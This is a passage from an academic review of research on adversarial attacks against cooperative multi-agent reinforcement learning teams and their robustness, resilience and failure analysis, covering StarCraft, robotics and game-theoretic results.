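*Model and Method* argues instead that attacks on trained teams may exaggerate the danger, because the agents never learned to expect an attacker. Ordinary image classifiers and lone agents haven't learned to expect one either, so this gives no reason to single out teams. The paper's own attack takes place during training, when the agents can still adapt. It alters some of the actions an agent tries out, but so slightly that teammates can't distinguish the interference from normal exploration. The attack still significantly reduced the teams' performance, so lack of preparation doesn't fully explain their brittleness.

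### What 82,620 experiments on teams can settle

The empirical study Li and colleagues published in October 2025 is far broader than any of the StarCraft attack studies. It covers 18 tasks in four simulated environments based on real robots or real data: dexterous robot hands, a swarm of quadrotor drones, traffic control and voltage control in a power grid. The teams trained with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO but designed for agents that differ from each other.

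Li and colleagues disturbed these teams in 13 ways. Six affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the environment itself, for example the mass of an object. The disturbances to observations and actions are random, chosen to make the next decision as bad as possible, or learned by an attacker that plans ahead, and each type affects either every agent or just one. The attacks on actions are much milder than Lin and colleagues' random Stalker. When one agent is the victim, 20% of its behaviour comes from the disturbance and the rest from its own policy.

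The total of 82,620 comes from multiplying 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training settings, five random seeds and 27 evaluations. That amounts to 3,060 training runs with 27 tests each. One test is undisturbed, 13 measure robustness and 13 measure resilience, which researchers often treat as the same thing. For a joint policy $\pi$ and a disturbance $u$, Li and colleagues define them as

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u\Big]$$

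Robustness is the reward that the team earns while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the reward it earns after the disturbance ends, starting from the state $s_u$ that the disturbance has produced by time $t_u$. A robust power grid keeps running through voltage fluctuations, and a resilient one returns to normal after a blackout. A team may have one without the other. For example, it might recover from almost any position but never grip precisely while its sensors are noisy.

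The study's most quoted result links robustness and resilience to "cooperation", by which Li and colleagues mean the reward of the undisturbed team. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better were also more robust and more resilient. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances became more damaging. The reported correlations of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience measure how closely this weakening followed the damage, not how strong the link was.

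$J_{\text{rob}}$ measures what a team still earns, not how much it loses, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that better cooperation makes teams more fragile. Suppose team A earns 100 points undisturbed and 60 under attack, while team B earns 80 and 55. Team A is more robust by this definition, although it lost 40 points and B lost only 25. The correlation between robustness and cooperation is also bound to weaken somewhat under disturbance, because without disturbance they are the same number and correlate perfectly.

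A high reward also doesn't show that the agents depend on each other. Two teams can earn the same reward even if losing any one member would make one team fail and barely affect the other. The study doesn't measure this dependence and includes no single agents, so its results can't show whether cooperation causes the brittleness it found.

Whether teams are more fragile than single agents may depend on the kind of attack. Li and colleagues compared the teams' results for every pair of disturbances, to see whether teams that resisted one also tended to resist the other. The correlations were lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each type ($p < 0.001$). They also differed between attacks on one agent and attacks on all, though the evidence for this is weaker ($p < 0.05$). Li and colleagues call such disturbances "uncorrelated", but a test for differences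 between correlations can't show that. Still, their findings can explain why teams trained with M3DDPG, an earlier method meant to make teams robust, withstand small disturbances to every agent but fail when a large one hits a single agent.

The choice of algorithm also affects robustness. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, probably because it adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

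### How much depends on training settings

Li and colleagues also varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Letting the critic learn faster than the policy generally helped, as did using Leaky ReLU, an activation function that still passes on a weak signal when its input is negative. Keeping the best version of a team from training, instead of the last one, also helped.

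Parameter sharing, in which all the agents use copies of the same network, was one of the standard practices that did harm on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects other agents, and that sharing makes it harder for agents to learn distinct roles. A further analysis found that sharing helped when the agents were all of the same kind. Researchers have often used shared networks in StarCraft, so some of the fragility they attribute to cooperation may come from sharing.

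The best settings for each task improved cooperation by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the settings by their combined effect on the same three measures. But when they applied the settings to ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, the gains were larger, at 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%.

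If changing the activation function and a few learning rates can raise robustness by about a third, with the same task and number of agents, then attacking one team with default settings gives rather weak evidence of how cooperation affects robustness. The same is true of single agents, so any comparison between the two should try several settings for each.

### Failures with no attacker

Most tests of cooperative teams disturb what the agents see or do. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such tests miss situations in which undisturbed agents fail to work together. To find these situations, they compare how much reward each agent expects is still to come, since agents that share a reward should roughly agree.

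Let $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ be the future reward that agent $i$ expects from its best action, given what it observes in state $s$. The disagreement in that state is the sum of the differences over all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big|\, Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \,\big|$$

If three agents expect 100, 90 and 20, their disagreement $D$ is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. Before testing a team, Gross and colleagues measure $D$ at the start of 25 episodes and set a threshold that about a tenth of starting positions exceed. Their method, DisQ, then runs only the episodes whose starting $D$ is above the threshold. Checking a position takes one calculation per agent, which is much less computation than playing the episode.

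The DisQ experiments used four small environments. In Simple Spread, between two and six agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can talk but not move, and has to guide the other to the right landmark. The other two are grid games, including one in which a knight and a wizard hold off zombies. The agents either shared one network or each trained their own.

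Each figure in the table is the percentage of episodes that failed, meaning their reward was among the worst 5% for random starting positions. The genetic search repeatedly combines and varies the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards.

| Task and networks | Random starts | Random with DisQ | Genetic search | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
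| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread with 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Disagreement between the agents often predicted failure, but using it to guide the search made the search worse for three agents with a shared network and had no effect in the zombie game. Gross and colleagues attribute the zombie game result to the game itself, where the two agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in that game involved no large disagreement at any point. In Simple Spread with two separately trained agents, 22% of the failures started with a large disagreement, and another 60% developed one later, when DisQ no longer measures it.

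These results support the third position but also complicate it. Two agents can each choose the action they estimate to be best and still collide, whereas a single policy that controls both has no separate estimates to conflict. This failure would be specific to teams, and an attacker could presumably exploit it by steering a team towards such situations.

The failures Gross and colleagues found may not have been failures of coordination. As they acknowledge, a low reward may also mean that one agent played badly. In Simple Spread, two agents with separate networks collided in 48% of the failed episodes and 22% of the others. With a shared network, they collided in 22% and 16%, a much smaller difference. Disagreement between the agents about expected reward can also be harmless. If only one agent can see an obstacle, it should expect less reward than its partner, and both estimates may be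 reasonable given what each agent knows. Some starting positions are also hard, and a single policy controlling both agents, which Gross and colleagues didn't train, might have done badly from them too.

### One body under one policy or several

A few robotics studies have controlled the same body with a single policy and with a team, a comparison mostly missing from the attack literature. In *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023) used a robot arm on a wheeled base, which has to bring the end of the arm to a target point. They trained a single policy that observes and controls everything, a pair of agents (one for the base, one for the arm) that both observe everything, and a pair that each act only on local observations.

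The single policy and the fully informed pair have the same information but differ in the number of agents. The two pairs differ in the information they have.

When the robot worked normally, all three versions completed the task, and on the real robot the single policy came closest to the targets. Zhao and colleagues then disabled the arm. On the real robot, the fully informed pair failed all three trials, the single policy was more stable than that pair, and the pair with local observations came closest to the targets. The three versions ranked in the same order in simulation, with ten runs for each of three targets. When the arm was disabled and also started in an unfamiliar position, only the pair with local observations succeeded consistently.

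For this robot, dividing control between two agents made things worse, but restricting what each agent could observe more than made up for it. The restriction probably helped because a disabled arm produces readings that were absent from every network's training, and those readings can't affect a base agent that never receives them.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the number of agents shouldn't matter. If every agent sees the full state $s$, the product form of the joint policy gives

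$$\nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \sum_i \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

Policy-gradient training multiplies this by an estimate of how good the joint action was. The estimate is the same for all agents because they share the reward, so a single policy and a team receive equivalent updates. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two is in what the agents observe.

Yet their own fully informed pair did worse than the single policy once the arm failed. They suggest that two networks with full inputs need more training data. The equation also describes only how policies learn from the states they visit. It doesn't determine how one large network or two separate ones will behave in states they did not visit in training, which is what a robustness test measures.

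They add a limit on how much a distant disturbance can affect an agent. If influence passes only between neighbours, one link per step, then a disturbance more than $\kappa$ links away takes time to arrive, and it can change the agent's discounted reward by at most

$$\frac{\bar{r}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the largest reward per step. With a common discount factor of 0.99 and $\kappa = 5$, this is still 94% of the most that the agent could ever earn, so the limit offers little practical assurance. Zhao and colleagues then apply it to the reward of the whole team. That step doesn't follow, because a disturbance that is far from one agent may be right next to another.

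*Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) found an advantage for central control over distributed control. The simulated crawler is a row of suckers joined by springs that contract in a fixed wave. At each moment, a sucker either grips the ground or lets go, and the reward is the speed of the whole body. Under distributed control, each sucker is an agent that senses only whether the springs beside it are stretched or compressed. Under central control, one agent senses all the springs and operates all the suckers.

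The central controller was faster and more robust when individual suckers failed, but it was much harder to train. With 12 suckers, it has to learn about eight million action values, whereas a sucker acting alone has at most eight. Dividing the body between a few control centres gave nearly the same speed and robustness with a small fraction of the training effort.

The difference from Zhao and colleagues' result may come from the task. A crawler moves well only if suckers along its whole length grip at the right times, so information about distant parts is useful. A wheeled base can approach a target without knowing much about the arm. Losing one of twelve suckers is also a smaller failure than losing an entire arm. Gagliardi and Seminara's central controller has more information than the separate suckers, so their comparison doesn't show whether the information or the single point of control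 made it more robust.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems* (2023) tested a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a four-legged robot with an arm. Faults in individual motors affected its decentralised policy less than they affected the alternatives, which included a central PPO policy. But the method is designed to reduce the influence that parts of the body have on each other, so the benefit may not come from having several agents. In *Learning Decentralized Multi-Biped Control for Payload Transport* (2024), two-legged robots carry a load together. Decentralised control failed less often than a central policy when there were two robots, but more often when there were three.

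### The experiment that is missing

None of these robots faced an attacker, who could time a fault to do the most damage. A controller that copes with ordinary faults may still fail against a well-chosen one, as Stahlhofen and colleagues' largest robot did.

No published study seems to have trained both a single policy and a team of agents to control the same body, then attacked both with the same total budget. In separate studies, one group's learned attacker drove a single HalfCheetah controller's reward below zero, and Pham and colleagues attacked a HalfCheetah divided among six agents. The studies used different training algorithms and attacks, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of cooperation.

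The missing experiment, which would isolate the effect of cooperation, could use the design from Zhao and colleagues, with HalfCheetah controlled by a single policy, a fully informed team or a team with local observations. In each case, the attacker could alter the same physical sensors, with the same limit on the total change to their readings. A change to a reading that two agents share would count once toward that limit. The researchers would also need to send random commands to the same joints, and to switch those joints off, to subtract the damage that takes no skill. Training each controller with several settings would guard against the effects that Li and colleagues found.

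If random commands then reduced the performance of the fully informed team and the single policy equally, but the learned attacker hurt the team much more, that would be good evidence that dividing control among cooperating agents creates a weakness of its own. If the attacker hurt both equally and only the team with local observations did better, the protection would come from limiting what each agent sees, and adding agents alone would not provide it. The result could well differ for a task like crawling, where distant parts must act in time with each other, so testing one robot would not be enough to answer the question.

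## Whether harm spreads from one agent to the others

A compromised agent may only stop contributing, as a broken machine would. In that case, contact between agents isn't a separate weakness, and the third position is right to attribute much of the damage to losing a member. But if the compromised agent also makes healthy teammates act badly, the first position is right about a kind of harm that a single agent cannot suffer.

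A fall in team reward doesn't show whether harm has spread from the attacked agent to the others. In a game where two agents earn the most by both choosing B, if an attacker makes one of them choose A, the team loses most of its reward even though the other agent still correctly chooses B. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the term self-sabotage for an agent acting against its own incentive in the game, which can happen when researchers train it to lower a teammate's reward. Self-sabotage is probably the easiest way to hurt a cooperative team, so an attacker trained only to lower the reward may never learn a subtler attack.

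Evidence that harm spreads therefore has to come from the healthy agents' behavior, or from a control in which the compromised agent acts at random or is missing.

### An attacker that sways its teammates

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to spread harm from one agent to the others. Minority influence is a term from social psychology for a few people winning over the majority. The attacker controls one team member and can influence the others only through that agent's ordinary moves. It cannot send messages, tamper with their observations or inspect their networks. It trains in a simulator with access to the full state and the reward, then acts on its own observations.

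To learn such moves, the attacker needs a measure of its influence on each victim. Mutual information is the obvious candidate. Let $a$ be the attacker's action, $b_i$ the next action of victim $i$, $s$ the state, and $\mathbf{v}$ the victims' current actions. Then

$$I(a; b_i \mid s, \mathbf{v}) = \underbrace{H(b_i \mid s, \mathbf{v})}_{\text{minority influence}} - \underbrace{H(b_i \mid s, \mathbf{v}, a)}_{\text{majority influence}}$$

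where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the victim's next action is to someone who doesn't know what the attacker did. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they do know. Suppose the attacker goes left or right equally often and the victim always follows. The first term is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, the second is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

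Li and colleagues keep only the first term. The victims' policies are fixed while the attacker's is still being learned, so the attacker can most easily reduce the second term by adapting to its victims. It can raise its score without changing their behaviour by choosing moves that fit what they were about to do. The experiments support this explanation. Rewarding the attacker for the full mutual information often made the attack weaker than using no measure of influence, and putting a larger weight on it weakened the attack further.

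The remaining term doesn't strictly measure influence either. A victim that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, whatever the attacker does, also has an entropy of 1 bit, although the mutual information is 0. A high score therefore doesn't prove that harm has spread.

Maximising this entropy pushes a victim towards choosing all its actions equally often, which may not be the worst thing it could do. Li and colleagues therefore replace the even spread of actions with a specific harmful target. A second learner, the targeted adversarial oracle, picks a target action for each victim at each step. It sees the full state, learns by trial and error which targets lead to the worst outcome for the team, and takes no part once training is over. For discrete actions, the attacker's reward becomes

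$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \sum_i \sum_b \big|\, p_i(b) - \mathbb{1}[b = b_i^*] \,\big|$$

where $r$ is the attacker's reward for harming the team, $p_i(b)$ is the predicted probability that victim $i$ takes action $b$, $b_i^*$ is its target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the influence term. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for the others. If a victim would take three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is the second, the inner sum is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.6. A move by the attacker that changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 halves it to 0.8.

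The oracle and the attacker adapt to each other as they learn. In one StarCraft battle, the oracle settled on fairly definite targets for two Marines that were easy to influence. It varied the target for a third, which was harder to influence, apparently because the attacker could at most keep that Marine from its best action.

### What the swayed agents did

This attack did more damage than four earlier methods in ten of twelve simulated tasks, six from StarCraft and six from Multi-Agent MuJoCo. All the victims were trained with MAPPO, and the attacker always controlled the first agent.

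Li and colleagues also tested the attack on ten e-puck robots, small wheeled machines that had to gather in one place from random positions in an indoor arena. The attacker got a higher reward when the robots ended up farther apart, so it could raise its reward by driving off alone. Under the other attacks, it drove off alone and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine joined the attacker instead of the group. Over ten runs per method, the new attack also scored significantly higher than each of the others.

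In the robot case, harm clearly spread, because a healthy robot went to the wrong place. The score alone cannot show this, since it also rises when a robot leaves by itself. The spread was limited, though, as the attacker misled only one robot.

In StarCraft, ten Marines, one of them the attacker, fought eleven enemy Marines. The other nine made two kinds of mistake. Some took a detour to the north and arrived late, so those who arrived first fought the whole enemy force alone and died. The Marines also spread their shots among many enemies. Suppose four Marines fight four enemies that each die after four hits. If all four Marines shoot the same enemy, one enemy dies every round, and the enemies fire 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 shots in all. If each Marine shoots a different enemy, all four enemies survive into the fourth round and fire 16 shots.

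Nine Marines with a useless tenth might also arrive late and scatter their fire. Li and colleagues did not test a random or absent teammate, and Peng and colleagues objected to work on this kind of attack for much the same reason. Li and colleagues did run the attack without the influence term ($\lambda = 0$) on one StarCraft map and on six-agent HalfCheetah. With the same agent compromised, adding the influence term increased the damage, so some of the extra harm probably passed through teammates. On HalfCheetah, however, the teammates are joints of a single body, so a badly timed push from one joint reaches the others mechanically whatever their policies do.

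### A study with a random control

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already included a random control in 2022. They suggested that a compromised agent can create situations unlike those its teammates met in training, where their networks respond unreliably. The attacker looks for the action that most changes what the others do:

$$\max_{a_m^*} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\, p(\mathbf{a}_{-m} \mid a_m, s) \,\big\|\, p(\mathbf{a}_{-m} \mid a_m^*, s) \,\big)$$

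Here $a_m$ is the compromised agent's normal action, $a_m^*$ is the action that replaces it, and $\mathbf{a}_{-m}$ are the actions of its teammates. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the teammates' action probabilities are the same in both cases, and grows as they differ more.

The study's abstract reports that the attacks cut the team reward by between 33% and 89.6%. But those figures don't measure how far the agent disturbed its teammates, because they come from a different attack in the same study, in which the agent sabotages itself by acting badly whenever it strongly prefers one action.

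The study compares four attacks on three tasks. In the navigation task, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In the deception task, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is their target, and the team does worse the farther it is from the target. The third task is a StarCraft battle between two groups of three Marines. The table gives the results for attackers with full knowledge of the team.

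| Task and measure | Steps attacked | No attack | Random actions | Timed self-sabotage | Aimed at teammates | Aimed at team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, landmarks covered | 25% | 1.611 | 1.311 | 1.308 | 1.007 | 1.102 |
| Navigation, landmarks covered | 100% | 1.611 | 0.502 | 0.562 | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Deception, distance to target | 25% | 0.163 | 0.225 | 0.418 | 0.196 | 0.188 |
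| Deception, distance to target | 100% | 0.163 | 0.540 | 0.688 | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| StarCraft, win rate | 25% | 95.5% | 32% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| StarCraft, win rate | 100% | 95.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attacker acted at every step, random actions did about as much damage as the more sophisticated attacks in navigation and StarCraft. The choice of attack mattered more when the attacker could act only a quarter of the time. At that rate, the team in navigation lost 0.60 landmarks to the attack aimed at teammates, twice as many as to random actions. In the deception task, though, the attack aimed at teammates did less harm than random actions at both rates.

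The navigation results are better evidence of spread than the headline figures, although Liu and colleagues don't point this out. The undisturbed team of three covered 1.611 landmarks on average. One agent can hardly cover more than one landmark at a time, so any two of them must have covered at least 0.611 between them. When one agent acted randomly, the whole team covered only 0.502, so the other two were covering fewer than before. If all three had originally contributed equally, those two lost more than half of their coverage.

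The attacker needed no skill to cause this harm to the healthy agents. They may have reacted badly to a teammate's odd movements, or the teammate may have bumped into them. The study doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Replays show some ways harm could spread. In navigation, the compromised agent left a landmark just as a teammate was arriving at another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks. In StarCraft, the compromised agent sometimes lured a teammate into starting the fight and then ran away.

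In the deception task, by contrast, the healthy agent kept to its half of the plan when the compromised agent abandoned the false landmark. By staying at the real landmark, it revealed which one was real, though the opponent didn't always take advantage. The harm came from the healthy agent's dependence on its teammate rather than from bad behaviour spreading to it.

### Striking the agents that come to help

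Teammates can often limit the damage from an attack on one agent by protecting it. The Wolfpack attack (Lee et al., ICML 2025) is designed to prevent this. It replaces one randomly chosen agent's action with a harmful one, then does the same to the teammates most likely to respond, usually over the next three steps.

To find the teammates likely to help, the attacker calculates how much each one's action values would change if QMIX learned from the first attack, and picks those with the largest changes. Another network predicts when the whole sequence of attacks would reduce $Q_{tot}$ the most.

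In a battle on the map MMM, the attacker forced one unit towards the enemy and then attacked four of its teammates. When it attacked the four nearest, a medical unit farther away healed the first unit while another shielded it. When it attacked the four chosen by the Wolfpack method, which included those two, the first unit died.

The table gives QMIX's win rates in per cent. The earlier attack targets one agent at a time. The last column is for teams that Lee and colleagues trained with WALL, their method of training against the Wolfpack attack.

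| Map | Helpers struck at once | No attack | Random attack | Earlier attack | Wolfpack | Wolfpack, after WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 99.2 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 31.0 | 90.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 99.8 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 39.8 | 92.2 |
| 8m | 3 | 97.6 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 11.4 | 83.6 |
| MMM | 4 | 99.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 10.4 | 95.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 4 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 98.8 |

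Lee and colleagues gave every attack the same number of steps, but the Wolfpack attack can strike more agents per step. On 8m, one four-step Wolfpack sequence replaces 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions, while four steps of the earlier attack replace four. The comparison is fairest on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where both attacks strike one agent at a time. The Wolfpack attack was much more harmful on 3m but less harmful on 3s_vs_3z.

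A further test on 8m and MMM kept the number of victims equal and changed only how the attacker chose them. Attacking the predicted helpers did more damage than attacking the nearest agents or choosing both the agents and the timing of the attacks at random.

These experiments show how much the teams rely on mutual help, and that an attacker who can reach several agents can exploit that reliance. They don't show that harm spreads from one agent to another on its own, because the attacker replaces the helpers' actions directly.

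WALL raised the average win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 39.4% to 93.4%, without lowering it in ordinary play. Results were similar for teams trained with two related algorithms. In one 8m battle, the units free to act spread out to disperse enemy fire, and the healthier ones moved forward to shield the first victim. Even training against random interference raised the average win rate to 63.5%, slightly more than training against the earlier attack (59.1%). The test attackers came from separate training runs but used the same kind of attack that WALL trained against.

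Much of the fragility thus seems to come from training with teammates that never fail. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) points out that most successful methods assume agents reliably carry out their chosen actions. In its method, an adversary causes malfunctions during training, but only selectively, because constant opposition can make a team too cautious to perform well.

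### Making agents see different things

Most observation attacks try to make a victim take a bad action. The attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, misleads one carefully chosen agent at each step. Andam and colleagues instead try to make agents disagree. If two agents have to catch a moving object together, seeing it in slightly different places may be enough to make them miss it.

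Their Misalign attack relies on the fact that agents in the same scene usually see related things. A network $f$ learns to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. The attacker then changes the observations, within a perturbation budget, to maximise the average error

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big\| f(o_{-i}) - o_i \big\|^2$$

It needs the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or networks. Data from 5,000 steps was enough to train $f$, and 1,000 often worked well too.

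A second attack, Hadamard, works even if the attacker cannot read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of positive and negative errors to each agent's observation. Any two agents' patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1), so no two agents have errors in the same direction.

In ten of the 22 tasks, agents forage for food on a grid. In some of these, any agent strong enough can collect an item alone, while in others all the agents must act on it at once. Pairs of tasks that differ in this rule come closer than most experiments to varying only the need for cooperation. The table shows how much longer episodes lasted under the Misalign attack with a budget of 0.2.

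| Grid and range of view | Ordinary version | All agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, whole grid | 52% | 104% |
| 8×8, two squares | 32% | 139% |
| 10×10, whole grid | 12% | 23% |
| 10×10, two squares | 14% | 66% |

The attack delayed the strictly cooperative team more in every pair. But with the largest budget, 0.75, it delayed the ordinary team more on the fully visible 8×8 grid, at 286% compared with 227% for the strictly cooperative team. The strictly cooperative team's delay had stopped rising by then, possibly because the episodes had reached their time limit.

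These results support the view that a greater need for cooperation makes a team more fragile, but they could occur without harm spreading between agents. If three agents must all reach the food at the right moment, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the team succeeds only 73% of the time, even though no agent's mistake affects what another does.

Andam and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise under the same limit. The Hadamard attack consistently did more damage than noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but had little advantage on three of the six StarCraft maps. Random noise also gives each agent different errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. Shifting every agent's observations in the same way and by the same amount would help isolate it. If the agents agreed on a false position for the food and still failed, disagreement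 would not be the cause.

No agent is compromised in these experiments, and most of the experiments disturb the whole team, so they don't need a control for the loss of an agent. In tests that disturbed only part of the team, the Misalign attack stayed strong as long as it reached at least half the agents. But Andam and colleagues measured the whole team's return, which doesn't show whether the undisturbed agents changed their behavior.

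### Following a failure through the team

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, look at individual agents instead, to find which one failed first. The first agent may fail slowly and a later one dramatically, so a monitor can flag a healthy agent before the one under attack.

Their method first checks how stable each agent's decision is. Let $J_i(o_i)$ be a cost that rises as agent $i$ becomes less committed to its preferred action. For a small change $\eta$ in the agent's observation, the method computes

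$$J_i(o_i + \eta) - \big( J_i(o_i) + \nabla J_i(o_i)^{\top} \eta \big)$$

which is the difference between the actual cost and a straight-line prediction. An unusually large difference means that a slight change in what the agent sees could alter its decision sharply. The first agent to exceed its normal range becomes the initial suspect.

The second stage uses the critic to work backwards from the suspect. If a teammate changes its action by $\delta$, the suspect's estimated cost changes by about $g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $g$ is the slope and $h$ the curvature. With $g = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the cost rises by 1 if the curvature is zero, by 1.5 if it is 4, and by 0.5 if it is −4. The method follows the strongest amplifying links back to their source.

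Shefin and colleagues' method identified the true source 88.2% to 99.4% of the time, in 500 episodes of the navigation task with three or five agents and 100 episodes of StarCraft. They report that disturbing agents in states with strong, amplifying influence led to significantly longer instability. This is direct evidence that disturbing one agent can destabilize the policies of others.

The evidence that the other agents then act badly is weaker, because an unstable decision may still be the right one. The links between agents should also be interpreted cautiously, because all the agents share a reward, so one agent's mistake lowers the future reward its teammates can expect even if they keep playing perfectly. The method also assumes that each episode has a single point of entry, so it treats every later failure as a consequence of the first.

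Harm can spread in at least some teams, as the first position holds. A healthy robot followed the attacker, and in the navigation task healthy agents covered fewer landmarks even when their teammate only acted at random. But the third position is right that the reported losses don't measure this effect, because none of the attack studies reports how the team performs without the compromised agent. To show how much of the loss comes from changes in the healthy agents' behavior, researchers could run the same battles with the compromised agent attacking, acting at random, and absent, and record what the healthy agents do in each case.

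## Whether robustness is harder in theory for a team

An experiment shows only the worst attack that somebody tried, while a mathematical model can cover the worst attack possible. Researchers have proved similar theorems about single agents and teams, and several of the difficulties they found in teams also affect single agents.

### A separate attacker for every agent

In the single-agent model of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker replaces the state that the agent sees. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends this model to a team with a shared reward. In its state-adversarial Markov game, every agent would see the true state $s$ without an attack. Each agent $i$ has its own attacker, which knows $s$ and shows the agent a state $\tilde{s}_i$ from an allowed set $B_i(s)$. The set includes $s$, so the attacker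 can also leave the state unchanged. The agent chooses its action based only on $\tilde{s}_i$. All the attackers try to lower the team reward.

Let $\pi$ be the team's joint policy, $\nu$ the attackers' joint policy, and $V_{\pi,\nu}(s)$ the expected discounted team reward starting from $s$. The worst case for a given team policy is

$$\bar{V}_\pi(s) = \min_\nu V_{\pi,\nu}(s)$$

Han and colleagues state four main results:

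- For every $\pi$ there is an optimal attacker $\nu^*$, with $V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s) = \bar{V}_\pi(s)$ in every state.
- There may be no policy $\pi^*$ that is best in every state, with $\bar{V}_{\pi^*}(s) \ge \bar{V}_\pi(s)$ for all $\pi$ and all $s$.
- There may be no robust Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ from which no agent or attacker can gain by changing only its own policy, whatever the starting state.
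- If the states and actions are finite in number, some policy maximises the worst-case expected value $\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\bar{V}_\pi(s_0)]$, an average over the possible starting states $s_0$.

As with a single agent, the first result holds because the attackers face an ordinary learning problem once the team's policy is fixed. The last result holds because the worst-case average changes continuously with the policy, so some policy maximizes it.

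### A game with no best policy

Han and colleagues prove the second result with a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions. The team receives a reward of 1 if the actions match in state M or differ in state D. Whenever the actions match, the game moves to the other state; otherwise it stays in the same state. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The attackers can show either state to either agent.

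| Policy | Worst case from M | Worst case from D |
|---|---|---|
| Match when seeing M, differ when seeing D | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy earns 100 from either state. If attackers make each state look like the other, it is wrong every time. The other policies ignore what the agents see, so deceiving the agents doesn't affect them.

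To be best in every state, a policy would have to earn 100 from D, as "always differ" does, and more than 0 from M. To earn anything from M, the agents must sometimes match on whatever the attackers show them. But the attackers can show them the same thing in D, where matching loses reward. Any policy that earns more than 0 from M therefore earns less than 100 from D, so no policy is best in every state.

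The worst-case average weights each state by how often the game starts in it. If the game always starts in D, "always differ" is best. If both starting states are equally likely, the last three policies tie with an average of 50.

The size of the sacrifice depends on the agents having no other information. If they could also see and remember the team reward, they could choose different actions on the first step, work out from the reward which state they were in, and play correctly from then on. That would earn 100 from D and 99 from M. No policy would be best in both states, but the agents would lose only one point.

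To find a robust policy in practice, Han and colleagues train the agents and attackers against each other. In a navigation task with three agents, where rewards are negative and higher is better, their team scored −401 against trained attackers. MADDPG's score fell from −389 without attackers to −538 with them, and MAPPO's fell from −382 to −572. The attackers came from training Han and colleagues' own method, which may have given that method an advantage.

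### The same difficulties with one agent

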